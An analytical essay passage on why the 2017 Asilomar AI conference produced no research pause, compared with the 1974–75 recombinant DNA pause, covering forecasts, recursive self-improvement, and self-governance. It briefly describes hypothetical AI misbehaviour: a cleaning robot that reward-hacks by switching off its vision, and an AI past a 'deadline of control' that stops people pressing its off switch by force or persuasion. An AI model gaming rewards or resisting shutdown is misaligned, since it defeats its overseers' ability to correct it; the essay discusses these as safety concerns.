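One explanation for the missing pause is that no AI research in 2017 was dangerous enough to stop. Bart Selman came close to this view in Puerto Rico in 2015, when he contrasted AI with the biologists' experiments. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A research pause needs a class of experiments that is hazardous to carry out.
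2. In January 2017 nobody could name such a class in AI.
3. No containment standard existed that could have taken the place of a pause.
4. If such a class had existed, the AI field would have deferred it.

A pause would have had nothing to stop if no AI experiments were hazardous, and the participants could not have written rules like the biologists' if no containment standard existed. But both could be true even if AI researchers would never have agreed to hold back. The argument rules this out with its fourth premise, that AI researchers were as willing to hold back as the biologists and only the technology differed.

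### What AI could do, and what researchers expected

In March 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. By the time of the conference, according to Slate Star Codex, it had become much stronger and was winning with moves that human masters had long ago dismissed as stupid. DeepMind employed a Go master to help explain the program's decisions to the programmers. The program was impressive and a little unsettling, but it only chose moves in a board game and could hardly hurt anyone.

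Researchers who worked on AI accidents also concentrated on modest dangers. Seven months before the conference, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five research problems and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean.
- Reward hacking: its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its vision.
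- Oversight: it has to decide what to throw away without asking the owner about every object.
- Exploration: it tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- Changed conditions: it uses habits learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

Amodei and colleagues thought that talk of extreme scenarios could become "unnecessarily speculative", so they chose problems that were "ready for experimentation today". Their paper proposed new experiments to make AI safer and did not call for suspending any work, whereas the biologists' letter of 1974 had treated certain experiments as dangerous. Dario Amodei, who had moved to OpenAI by January 2017, spoke on the workshop's red-team panel and on a conference panel about the technical research agenda.

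A survey from the same summer gives the best evidence of what the wider field expected. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. Katja Grace, the lead author, had written the case study of the biologists' meeting. She and two co-authors attended the 2017 conference, but the results came out a few months after it.

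The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching it within 45 years, or by about 2061, and a 10% chance within nine years. The table shows this forecast and those for several other events.

| Event | Years from 2016 to a 50% chance |
|---|---|
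| Writing simple, efficient Python programs from examples | 8 |
| Writing a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 10 |
| Beating the best Go players after only as many practice games as they have played | 18 |
| Routinely proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 43 |
| High-level machine intelligence | 45 |
| Automating the job of AI researcher | 80 to 124, depending on where respondents had studied |
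| Automating every occupation | 122 |

Both forecasts and AI systems have changed a lot since 2017. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026).

There was reason to doubt the survey's forecasts even in 2016. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job, yet respondents expected the automation of all jobs to come 77 years after such machines. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had taken it in North America expected it in 74. These inconsistencies make the survey poor evidence that the technology was decades away, though it is good evidence that most researchers thought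 so.

Although respondents expected high-level machine intelligence to be far off, 70% thought an excerpt from Stuart Russell's argument that highly advanced AI might be dangerous pointed to at least a moderately important problem. But 63% thought that working on it at that time was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that high-level machine intelligence would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction. The median respondent also gave a 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than people at everything within two years of its arrival.

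By 2016 many machine-learning researchers accepted that superintelligence posed a problem, but they saw it as one for later. They were more engaged with the subject than the people Müller and Bostrom (2016) described in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Explaining why they surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom wrote that some people were concerned about superintelligence, while others ignored it or considered it science fiction.

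### Restraint on uses

The first premise is hard to deny, because a research pause stops experiments by definition. But people can also agree to hold off on using a technology that is harmless to develop. FLI had asked for this kind of restraint in its 2015 letter on autonomous weapons.

The 2017 conference discussed another possible candidate for a pause, the use in court of programs that cannot explain their decisions. Many machine-learning programs have this limitation. A Slate Star Codex post gives the hypothetical example of a prisoner who asks why he was denied parole and learns that nobody can find out. The participants could have asked courts not to use such programs until they could explain their decisions, which would have specified both what to pause and when to resume. Principle 8 describes the explanation that a system used in court should give, but it includes no request that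 courts wait for systems that can give one.

The biologists had a practical reason to concentrate on experiments, because they controlled their own laboratories and had no authority over armies or hospitals. Most academics at the 2017 meeting had no authority over courts or armies either. But companies such as Google decided both what their researchers built and what went into their products, so they could have promised to keep a certain kind of system out of use even if building one was safe.

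Software also makes it harder to separate a safe experiment from its dangerous results. A researcher can train a program without harming anyone and then publish it, and anyone with a copy can use it. So even if every AI experiment in 2017 was safe to run, something may still have been worth deferring.

### How conjectural the hazards of 1974 were

Taken literally, the second premise is false, because someone proposed a class of AI systems that nobody should build. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Steunebrink, 2017), the slides of a workshop talk on 4 January 2017, quotes three of the organisers' drafts from the survey they sent out before the meeting. Draft 11A begins "No AI system should be created". It applies to any system with a "conceivable chance" of causing a global catastrophe, unless credible and disinterested experts find the risk worth taking.

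This prohibition has the form of a pause and is the closest thing to one in the known papers of the meeting. But the class it covers is extremely vague, because a determined critic can conceive of a route to catastrophe from almost any powerful program, and a developer can call the same route inconceivable. The published principles contain no such prohibition.

A defender of the argument can reply that the draft named a fear but no actual experiments, though the biologists also acted on conjecture. Grace found that they often called the risks speculative and considered them very improbable and hard to estimate. They had no comparable cases to generalise from and no standard way to assess the danger. Some reasoned from natural selection, as Bernard Davis did when he argued that the new organisms would be at a disadvantage in nature and so posed no risk to the public. Others worked through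 scenarios, such as what would happen if gut bacteria changed all over the world. A proper assessment needed virology, bacteriology and the epidemiology of infectious disease, which the participants probably did not know well enough.

The biologists were still guessing about the dangers in 1975, after seven months of pause. Berg and colleagues gave "ignorance" as their reason for caution. They reported that scientists knew little about how well laboratory bacteria survived in the outside world, and nothing about whether bacteria carrying DNA from higher organisms could infect animals or people. Grace writes that the dangers eventually appeared "close to non-existent". If a pause required a demonstrated hazard, the biologists would have had no grounds for theirs either.

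However, a conjectural danger can still be immediate. Grace points out that the biologists feared specific events that could very soon follow from experiments they could do with existing equipment. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled that the participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away. The table compares their fears with the fear of self-improving AI in 2017.

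| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Self-improving AI, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Had it harmed anyone? | Not as far as anyone knew | Not as far as anyone knew |
| Could researchers do the experiment they feared? | Yes | No, only small and harmless versions |
| How might it cause harm? | Altered gut bacteria spread cancer genes, toxins or drug resistance | A system becomes too capable for people to control |
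| When might the harm begin? | Almost at once | After decades, by most forecasts |
| Did leading researchers worry? | Many did, though some soon changed their minds | They were divided |

The second premise therefore needs rewording as the claim that nobody in January 2017 could name AI experiments that researchers were able to carry out and that many of them thought might cause a serious accident. This claim is probably true, and it identifies a real difference between 2017 and 1974.

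The argument that there was nothing to pause would be stronger if forecasts had been more certain that advanced AI was far off. The survey's respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at everything by about 2025, and the biologists had acted on dangers they considered very improbable. Technology can also arrive without warning. Baltimore told Grace that he did not know of anyone who had predicted the efficient methods for joining DNA that appeared in 1973. The biologists could cope with the surprise because they called their pause about a year later. Waiting for a dangerous class of AI experiments to appear was reasonable only if AI researchers would respond as quickly.

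### Pausing before a standard exists

The third premise assumes that a meeting needs a containment standard before it can act. But the biologists began their pause seven months before they had one, and *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* gave the lack of adequate containment as a reason for pausing.

But the biologists could build on existing containment methods. According to Berg and colleagues, the high-risk laboratory in their scheme was a type of facility designed to contain highly infectious microbes. They also expected the weakened bacteria they were planning to make the experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". A biologist who postponed an experiment in 1974 could reasonably hope to do it before long.

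AI researchers in 2017 did not agree on which barriers would work. Locking a program inside an isolated computer resembles physical containment, but Steunebrink argued that whoever controls a powerful entity must be at least as powerful as it is. He concluded that an AI much more powerful than people would have to control itself, so its teachers would have to instil stable ethical limits before the "deadline of control", his term for the moment when the AI could stop someone from pressing the off switch, by force or by persuasion.

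If he was right, no laboratory design could have contained AI as airlocks and filters contained organisms in biology labs, and nobody could say when a better safeguard would be ready. People have more reason to refuse a pause with no foreseeable end than one that should be over within a year, because they would give up far more. The missing standard helps explain why a pause would have been unpopular, but it better explains why the participants wrote no containment rules, since they could not have matched experiments to safeguards that nobody had designed.

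### What AI researchers would have done

The fourth premise concerns a choice that AI researchers did not face in 2017, so events at the conference cannot confirm or refute it. The biologists' experience suggests that researchers may comply with a request they dislike, at least for a few months. The National Library of Medicine records that many scientists protested against the 1974 letter but that laboratories still observed the pause.

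The biologists Berg, Watson and Maxine Singer all noticed that people tended to believe their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Robert Pollack, who had raised the alarm about Berg's experiment, told Grace that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake. Berg's committee kept its list of deferred experiments short partly so that others would be more likely to accept it. AI researchers could easily have had the same bias. They might then have agreed that a class of experiments was dangerous but disagreed about whether their own work belonged to it.

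A better test is what developers did as their systems became more capable. The useful cases are those in which developers considered some work hazardous and were free to postpone it. The fourth premise would be plausible if they usually waited, and hard to believe if they usually went ahead. The test is imperfect because developers had more money and more rivals by then than in 2017, so some might have accepted a pause in 2017 that they would refuse a few years later.

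### A deferral that would have cost little

Suppose the participants had agreed that nobody would build an AI system designed for recursive self-improvement until its developers could undo every change it made to itself and independent researchers had verified that each new version stayed within set limits. This would have been a pause even though very few people were doing such work.

The organisers had drafted something similar. Draft 10, as Steunebrink quotes it, states that people should do most of the work of designing AI, and that any system that creates or changes algorithms, including its own, has to keep "verifiable safety of the full new system". A developer who could not verify the new system would have had to stop. The revised version on the same slide requires only "strict safety and control measures", the phrase kept in Principle 22. Steunebrink showed the slide the day before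 the conference opened, so the organisers had probably dropped the firmer requirement before the breakout groups met and before the final survey, with its 90% rule.

The hypothetical deferral would have affected almost no AI research. Work on AlphaGo, speech recognition and self-driving cars could have continued under any sensible interpretation. The survey's respondents expected that machines would not be able to do an AI researcher's job for at least 80 years, so by their own forecasts most would have retired before the agreement affected them.

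A pause would have been harder on a few people. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, reports that FLI had recommended a grant of $196,650 for Steunebrink's project on self-modifying AI. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016) had already introduced the type of system he worked on. FLI would have been asking one of its own grant recipients to stop building the systems it had paid him to study, and he was studying how to make them safe. The agreement would have needed an exception for safety research, and other developers might then have described their work as safety research.

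Still, a pause can cover work that nobody is ready to do, as long as people can describe it. If AI researchers were willing to defer dangerous experiments, they could have said so while giving up almost nothing, which weakens the claim that the field lacked only a target. The argument explains why they did not stop any current research, but not why they made no promise about later research. Its defenders have two replies.

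### Whether anyone could define the work

One reply is that nobody could define recursive self-improvement well enough to base a pause on it. FLI itself used the term loosely. In *How Can AI Learn to Be Safe?*, an article on FLI's website, Davey (2016) described future machines that would understand and improve their own design, or create entirely new machines more capable than themselves. It is unclear whether a program that designs a better program for recognising photographs fits this description.

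Some researchers also said that they had been building self-improving systems for decades. At the workshop, Schmidhuber (2017) claimed in *Learning how to Learn Learning Algorithms* to have produced concrete algorithms for recursive self-improvement in 1987, 1993, 1994 and 2003. The 1994 algorithm lets a program change its own code, regularly checks whether it has earned rewards faster since each change, and undoes changes that were not followed by lasting improvement. In a 1997 experiment, two simulated agents had to deal with two doors and two keys. By modifying themselves, they cut the steps needed for each attempt from about 300,000 to about 5,000.

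That is a sixtyfold gain from recursive self-modification, and it threatened nobody. Read literally, the imagined deferral would have covered it, along with student projects based on the same idea. Deciding what counts as recursive self-improvement was still difficult well after 2017. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* describes a program that uses the language model GPT-4 to improve other programs and then itself. The paper's subtitle calls this recursively self-improving code generation, but its abstract says that it is "not full recursive self-improvement", because the language model does not change.

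Yet researchers had tried to define the term before the conference. Roman Yampolskiy, who was at Asilomar, offered definitions and surveyed types of self-improving software in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015). Schmidhuber also drew a fairly clear line between a system that can rewrite its own learning algorithm, which counts in his view, and one that only adjusts a few settings, which does not. By that standard AlphaGo does not count, because it improved by playing against itself with a learning method that its programmers had written.

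A definition that covers some harmless work can also be good enough. The biologists set a 10-litre limit on some cultures, which anybody could measure, though it was not a natural boundary between safe and dangerous. The AI researchers could similarly have exempted small programs, for instance by setting a limit on computing power. They would have had to pick the number more or less arbitrarily.

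The participants also accepted the term "recursive self-improvement" in Principle 22, so it was arguably clear enough to use in a pause. People could reasonably demand a more exact definition for a pause, because a researcher covered by mistake would have to stop work rather than just take more care. The difficulty of defining the work was therefore a good reason to reject a hasty text, but a weaker reason not to try to write a better one.

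### The danger of fixing the wrong target

The other reply is that rules written too early may cover the wrong things. Sydney Brenner, who helped organise the 1975 meeting, later mocked the American guidelines that followed it. A reader's comment on Slate Star Codex quotes his complaint that they required stricter containment for DNA from a dangerous organism without considering how a collection of cloned fragments could recreate the danger. By the same logic, Brenner wrote, lion DNA would need stricter containment than pussycat DNA. Another reader defended the biologists because scientists at the time could not tell what most genes did.

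The biologists' safeguards also had faults. Grace reports that the weakened *E. coli* they relied on was less crippled than they believed. If the organisms had been as dangerous as people feared, the rules would have given less protection than expected.

Steunebrink called the approach to self-improvement in draft 10 "wrong and unsafe". He wanted developers to raise an AI from simple beginnings and test repeatedly whether it understood ethical limits. The AI would change itself in small, tentative steps, rate each change over time, and undo those that failed. This method requires no advance proof that a change is good, so a deferral that insisted on such proof would have blocked his work until that proof existed, even if his method was safer. He had a professional interest in criticizing the draft's approach, but the disagreement was real, and the participants had no experiments that could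 settle it.

A rule might also have exempted the wrong systems. Amodei and colleagues wrote that systems which only give recommendations to people, such as speech systems, typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm". They were more concerned about machines that act directly on the world, such as those that control industrial processes. That distinction was sensible in 2016, but a rule based on it might have exempted programs that only produce text. The self-improving program in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* later relied on a model that only produced text.

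A poorly aimed rule does less damage if somebody can correct it. Grace notes that the biologists' guidelines became less strict as evidence accumulated. The 2017 participants had no equivalent of the NIH that could revise a deferral, so laboratories might have kept following an outdated rule or, more probably, ignored it.

The two replies make the missing deferral less damaging to the argument, because even willing researchers might have failed to agree on a text. If a field ready to defer dangerous work had a 40% chance of adopting this deferral in 2017, and an unwilling field had a 20% chance, the probability of no deferral would be 60% for the willing field and 80% for the unwilling one. Someone who had considered the two equally likely should then put the probability that the field was unwilling at 0.8 / (0.6 + 0.8), or about 57%.

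These figures are invented, and a reader who thinks the definition was easy to write would give the willing field a higher chance. At 80%, the result rises to 0.8 / (0.2 + 0.8), or 80%. But the unwilling field's chance should perhaps be higher too, since researchers who didn't intend to give anything up could have signed a promise that required almost no sacrifice.

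## The argument that the AI field governed itself more weakly

In 2017 hardly anyone was building self-improving AI, yet the participants at Asilomar did not agree to postpone it. One explanation is that AI researchers were worse than molecular biologists at restraining one another. Self-governance is restraint that a research field sets for its own members without legal compulsion. It is strong if it can bind them even when complying means giving something up, so keeping a promise to do what they already do is not evidence of strength.

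A fishing village that wants to leave a bay alone until the fish recover needs a mandate, meaning that someone the others will listen to has to propose it. It also needs membership, meaning that the people who fish there have to belong to the village and accept that its agreements apply to them. The village can do more if it owns the boats (control of resources), if neighbours can see who goes out at night (checking) and if a cheat loses something (sanction). It may succeed without having all five, since people who would be ashamed to break their word may not need fines.

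| Part | Molecular biology, 1974–75 | AI, January 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A conference vote, then a National Academy of Sciences committee | A private non-profit acting on its own initiative |
| Membership | A fairly small field with a common profession | Many kinds of researcher and engineer with no common training or licence |
| Control of resources | Mainly one public funder | Companies that paid for their own laboratories, and many separate funders |
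| Checking | No inspectors, but colleagues who read each other's results | No inspectors, and companies that could keep work secret |
| Sanction | Loss of reputation and, after the 1975 meeting, of federal money | Loss of reputation at most |

### Who could ask researchers to stop

Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes how the biologists got their mandate. At the 1973 conference on nucleic acids, two researchers asked the chairs to schedule a discussion of hazards. The next morning, after about half an hour of discussion, the participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. When the academy wanted someone to lead a study, Maxine Singer, one of the chairs, suggested Berg. Berg chose the other members himself, but the academy's life sciences assembly endorsed their recommendations. Fredrickson thinks the endorsement helped counter the impression that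 a handful of Americans had stopped a powerful science on impulse.

No gathering of AI researchers had asked FLI to act for them. The field had organisations that could have given FLI a mandate. AAAI had run a panel in 2009, and Conn lists one of its representatives, Rao Kambhampati, among the speakers on policy in 2017. Francesca Rossi, who helped organise the meeting, was president of another major AI conference. But neither AAAI nor that conference appears among the sponsors, and FLI published the principles under its own name.

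The two fields also differed in their membership. Fredrickson describes the biologists as scattered among universities and non-profit laboratories but united in a worldwide profession with the same objectives and ethic. Grace quotes the historian Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote that the list of signatories to the 1974 letter "reads like a Who's Who in molecular biology". She also reports that the astronomer Martin Rees, who later attended the 2017 meeting, suspected that the field's small size had made a voluntary consensus easier.

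The profession had its own divisions. Fredrickson counts three or four subcultures at the 1975 meeting, including virologists, "plasmid engineers" and specialists in bacterial viruses, each worried that outsiders would restrict its work. The 1974 letter offended Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, partly because *Nature* had dropped a word from it, which made it appear to ban his long-standing research. But these scientists understood one another's experiments well enough to argue about them.

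Patrick Lin doubted that AI had a comparable profession. He told Conn that "there is no AI community", only programmers, engineers, roboticists and data scientists whom outsiders grouped under one name. It would be hard to set a code of ethics for an industry with no clear boundary. Conn suggested that AI might simply be younger than law or medicine. Lin agreed in part, but thought the subject would always draw on different fields because it raises statistical, social and political questions as well as programming ones.

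Lin's point is strongest for a code meant to cover everyone who writes AI software. A pause on the most ambitious work would have needed far fewer people to cooperate, many of whom knew each other and had come to Asilomar.

The biologists also had more contacts abroad. About 60 of the scientists Berg invited came from 12 countries outside the United States, and five of those who attended came from the Soviet Union. The 2017 attendees realised they lacked such contacts in China and Russia, although Andrew Ng of the Chinese company Baidu spoke on one panel. But such contacts have limits. At the end of the 1975 meeting, a Soviet delegate said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community, even though members of his delegation were involved in a secret weapons programme.

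### Money, inspection and penalties

NIH was the main funder of both the 1975 conference and the research, and Fredrickson's list of participants includes at least eleven people who worked at NIH. The National Library of Medicine says biologists were already used to guidance from NIH committees, so they did not have to accept a new kind of authority.

On 28 February 1975, the day after the conference ended, NIH's new advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories in the United States. These laboratories therefore had rules to follow almost sixteen months before NIH issued its full guidelines. Besides Watson, Cohen and Lederberg, Fredrickson names Waclaw Szybalski of Wisconsin and Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute in Paris as opponents of the statement. The four Americans among these opponents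 still had to follow the rules in any federally supported work.

FLI also funded some research, but its 37 grants went mainly to work on making AI safe and beneficial. Conditions on those grants would hardly have affected the laboratories that built the most capable systems, because parent companies or private donors funded those laboratories.

Neither field had inspectors, but the way scientists earn credit gave biologists an informal check. Fredrickson explains that a scientist who claims a discovery has to publish the evidence so that others can confirm it. A biologist who secretly did a deferred experiment therefore could not have claimed credit for the result without revealing the experiment. AI researchers also published a lot, but a company could profit from a system without explaining how it worked.

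The biologists had reason to fear the law. On the last evening of the 1975 meeting, a law professor, Roger Dworkin, described the lawsuits that might follow if their research harmed someone, and suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over their rules. According to Grace, the talk frightened the audience and encouraged them to agree on recommendations the next day. This pressure came from outside the field, so it was not itself self-governance, but it gave scientists a reason to accept rules from their colleagues, since others might write worse ones.

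### Berg's warning about companies

In 2008 Berg warned that the approach he had helped to create would not work once industry became involved. Blue and Hogan quote his advice that scientists from publicly funded institutions should find common cause with the public as early as possible. He wrote that "it will simply be too late" once company scientists dominate the research.

He had made a related argument four years earlier. Berg (2004) argues that a similar conference would fail to settle newer disputes, such as those over stem cells and genetically modified crops, partly because of economic self-interest and conflict over deeply held ethical and religious values.

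Company representatives attended the 1975 meeting. Cobb (2025) mentions them in *Money and murder*, and Fredrickson's list includes six participants who worked for companies or their research institutes, about 4% of the people there, excluding the press. In 2017 the share was about 28%.

Commercial work weakens several parts of self-governance. An employee can't promise to stop a project that their employer wants to continue. A company has reasons to keep its work secret, which makes the work harder to check. Companies may also lose a market by waiting, while university scientists risk losing credit for a discovery. Rees suspected that an agreement like the one in 1975 would be harder to reach today because of stronger competition and commercial pressure.

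But companies do not always undermine restraint. Grace found that they followed the NIH guidelines more rigorously than most academic organisations, even though nobody required them to. They had strong incentives and more money to spend on safety. But the guidelines mostly covered how to do the work, so a company with a good laboratory could comply and still develop its product. A research pause would have required companies to suspend work.

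It is also unclear whether Berg's deadline had passed by 2017. The largest group at the conference still came from universities, but some of the most ambitious research had already moved to DeepMind and its rivals. Public scientists could have proposed a pause, but it would not have worked without the companies' cooperation.

### Blue and Hogan's charge of industry control

Blue and Hogan use Berg's warning to criticise the 2017 meeting directly. They contrast the publicly funded scientists of 1975 with the rich individuals and technology organisations behind the later meeting, "all with vested financial interests in AI development". In their account, these backers used the principles to keep control of the rules for their own industry. Blue and Hogan also argue that the meeting gave the public no chance to shape the agenda, and that it drew attention towards speculative disasters and away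 from harms that AI was already causing, such as surveillance, discrimination and worse working conditions.

Some of their evidence is wrong. They say over 1,000 people attended, but FLI's caption to the group photograph lists 157, including 16 who missed the picture.

Blue and Hogan also name six scholars of AI's social effects who they say were "conspicuously absent" from the conference. But the caption places one of them, Meredith Whittaker, in the seated row next to Tegmark. It does not list the other five, who include Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Emily Bender. Blue and Hogan count the Distributed AI Research Institute as absent too, but Gebru did not found it until 2021.

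Several other industry critics and civil rights advocates took part. Kate Crawford, who later wrote a book on the costs of AI that Blue and Hogan cite, spoke on the law panel. Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch spoke on the policy panel.

The charge that much of the programme concerned ways to get round regulation is equally hard to support. The organisers' question for the session on law was how to update legal systems and treaties to keep pace with AI. "All" is also an overstatement, because four of the seven members of the scientific committee worked mainly at universities, though some academics also had ties to companies.

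The corrected record still supports part of the criticism. Company employees held the other three seats on the committee, governments hardly took part, and people outside the invited group had no vote on the text. Being on a panel also does not show that someone influenced the principles.

The organisers' exclusions made the principles less representative but did not necessarily make a pause less likely. If they had invited more critics of present-day AI, those critics might have proposed limits on harmful uses, such as opaque programs in court, but would have needed the support of 90% of an even more divided group. The charge of industry control is more relevant to the lack of a pause, because companies would have borne much of the cost of stopping and had enough people at the meeting to block any principle by themselves.

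### Why AI principles rarely bind

Later critics have made similar complaints about AI ethics as a whole. Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, compared it with medical ethics in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). Doctors share the aim of helping patients and owe them legal duties. They also have a long professional history, tested methods for turning principles into practice, and bodies that can hold them to account. Mittelstadt argued that AI developers lacked all of these, and that agreement on broad principles could hide deep political and moral disagreements.

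Blue and Hogan attribute to Luke Munn and others the harsher view that developers use such principles to avoid regulation and public scrutiny. They also cite a review of 47 AI ethics guidelines by Attard-Frost and colleagues, who concluded that business norms of competition and secrecy undermine fairness, accountability and transparency in practice. Blue and Hogan use Google's dismissal of Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who both worked on AI ethics there, as an example of how principles may do little to change a company.

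The comparison with medicine explains why a code of conduct for AI would be hard to enforce, but it is less useful for comparing the two Asilomar meetings. Like AI researchers, molecular biologists did not need a licence to do research, and no professional board could bar them from the field if they cloned a toxin gene. They also disagreed about the risks. But by the end of the 1975 meeting, they had a precise text and a funder ready to apply it.

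Part of the weakness in 2017 may have come from the principles themselves. Most were so vague that even a strict professional board could not have told what counted as a breach, let alone disciplined a researcher for one. This makes it risky to treat the lack of enforcement as evidence of a weak field. Weak institutions may still have contributed to the vagueness, because participants had little reason to argue over exact terms that nobody would apply.

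### A pause that nobody enforced

The 1974 pause is the strongest evidence against an explanation based on funders and penalties. As far as anyone knows, biologists complied with it for about seven months, despite many protests, before NIH adopted any rules. Because they stopped when there was very little control over their resources, checking of their work or punishment for violations, these factors can't explain much of the difference between the two fields.

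Defenders of the argument can reply that NIH, which set up its advisory committee during the pause, influenced researchers before it had rules. A biologist who depended on NIH grants and colleagues' reviews had good reason not to ignore a request from the leaders of the field. This is plausible, but the informal pressure worked only because those leaders had standing and other biologists cared about their opinion.

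The request could affect scientists who had not signed it, as it did Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist at the University of Alabama. About a month after the letter appeared, he sent its authors a 16-page reply and sent hundreds of copies to other biologists. He endorsed their aims, though not necessarily the scope of their recommendations, and argued for tighter limits in some respects. He also promised to stop his current plasmid experiments and not to begin any that joined animal-virus DNA to plasmids. This was a real sacrifice, and because he had promised publicly, it was harder for him to change his mind quietly.

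Biologists did not always keep their agreements. By 1971 Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at NIH, had developed hybrids of SV40 and a virus that causes respiratory infections. Unlike most such hybrids, they could reproduce by themselves. Lewis was reluctant to share them unless recipients acknowledged the possible danger and took precautions, and James Watson, who had not received any, confronted him and listed ways to force him to share them. NIH later approved a written agreement for researchers who wanted the viruses, but Fredrickson reports that a number of them failed to honour it.

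The agreement about the viruses was between NIH and individual recipients, while the 1974 pause was public and applied to everyone. Breaching the pause would have damaged a scientist's reputation across the field, and those who waited gave no advantage to rivals, who were waiting too. The pause was also narrow, and a meeting was planned for the following year. So molecular biologists were perhaps no more virtuous than AI researchers, but the request they received was fairly easy to follow and would have been embarrassing to defy.

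Nobody made such a request of AI researchers in 2017, so their ability to honor one was never tested. Some participants would probably have taken it seriously. Lin told Conn that he often quoted a newspaper article in which Rees urged scientists to forgo risky or unethical experiments. A letter from a dozen leading researchers would have tested the field better than a vote on general principles. But AI had fewer people in Berg's position. Grace observed in 2015 that AI researchers rarely led action on the risks.

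### What the company heads could have done

In one respect, the leaders at the 2017 meeting had more power than Berg, who could give instructions in his own laboratory but had to persuade everyone else. Someone like Sam Altman or Hassabis might direct dozens of researchers or more, and the executives above them controlled budgets, computers and jobs. A company can also check what its employees are doing and dismiss those who disobey. It can stop its own work without asking the rest of the field, as OpenAI did with part of its training in 2026. Lin thought that ethics comes "top-down" and that employees of a bad chief executive would naturally do bad things.

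The claim that AI governed itself weakly because companies did the research faces a serious objection. Within each company, control over resources, checks on researchers and sanctions were stronger than in molecular biology. Self-governance was weak between companies, because nobody could assure a company that its rivals would also stop.

A simple example shows why that assurance matters. Suppose the head of a laboratory gives these values to the possible outcomes of an agreement to hold back:

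| | All rivals hold back | At least one rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| This laboratory holds back | 8 | 2 |
| This laboratory goes ahead | 7 | 4 |

The head would rather see everyone hold back than win the race. If *q* is the probability that all the rivals hold back, holding back is worth 8*q* + 2(1 − *q*) and going ahead is worth 7*q* + 4(1 − *q*). Holding back is better only if *q* is greater than 2/3. With one rival, 90% confidence that it will hold back is enough. With four rivals who decide independently, 90% confidence in each gives a *q* of 0.9⁴, or about 65.6%, which is just below 2/3, so even this cautious head goes ahead.

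The biologists' pause held, although by the same reasoning it should have collapsed, because they had many more rivals. A cheat probably did them less harm. A rival who broke the pause might gain a few months on one experiment, and would have to publish it to get any credit. If holding back while a rival goes ahead is worth 3.9 instead of 2, the head needs only about 9% confidence that everyone else will keep the agreement. The harm from being the only one to keep a promise may therefore matter more than the number of people who make it, though these values are invented.

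The company heads also had limited authority. Google owned DeepMind, and executives of public companies answered to shareholders. Researchers who disliked a pause could have moved to a rival. These limits would have mattered much less for a promise about self-improving systems. Such a promise would also have given the companies time to arrange a way to check on one another. The heads had enough authority to make that promise in 2017, so weak self-governance does not explain why none of them did.

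### Whether 1975 deserves to be the standard

Some critics think the biologists, the better example in the comparison so far, governed themselves badly. On the third morning of the 1975 meeting, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of activist scientists. Jonathan Beckwith, whose team had been the first to isolate a gene, helped write it. The group did not believe that molecular biologists could regulate the work wisely on their own, and wanted the pause to continue until the public had more of a say. Participants never formally discussed the letter at the meeting.

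Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy and "making it in private" (quoted in Hurlbut 2019). *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that scientists who follow the Asilomar model first narrow the questions to the risks they know best, and so shape which forms of governance a society considers. It also rejects the idea that geneticists have a right to push their research to its limits unless they endanger public health. Blue and Hogan agree with Parthasarathy's *Governance Lessons for CRISPR/Cas9 from the Missed Opportunities of Asilomar* (2015) that the model is poor and politically dangerous because its scope and participation are limited.

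Others objected to how the organisers ran the meeting. Grace reports that the writer Henry Bourne, relying on what Cohen and Boyer had told him, claimed the atmosphere was so unpleasant that scientists were afraid to speak or vote honestly. If he is right, the apparent consensus was partly due to intimidation. But several prominent scientists opposed the statement openly, and both of Bourne's sources were critics of the process.

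Berg defended the narrow agenda by arguing that the other issues were far in the future, while laboratories were about to do the experiments. He also denied that the meeting was secretive. Reporters made up more than 10% of the participants and could criticise everything they heard after it ended. The organisers recorded the sessions and let any speaker ask them to stop the tape, but nobody did. FLI's rule of discretion made the 2017 meeting less open to reporters, though a much wider range of professions debated the text.

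These criticisms don't refute the claim that biology governed itself more strongly, because a group such as a cartel can bind its members effectively without having the right to decide for everyone else. But the restrictions set in 1975 may have been weaker than those a meeting with public participation would have set, since the people who asked for more participation also wanted a longer pause.

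The critics also object that the biologists used self-regulation to keep legislators away. The biologists did avoid restrictive national laws, but politicians and the public still intervened. Fredrickson describes about five years of hearings, draft bills and attempts to stop the research in court. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily banned the work and then set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists.

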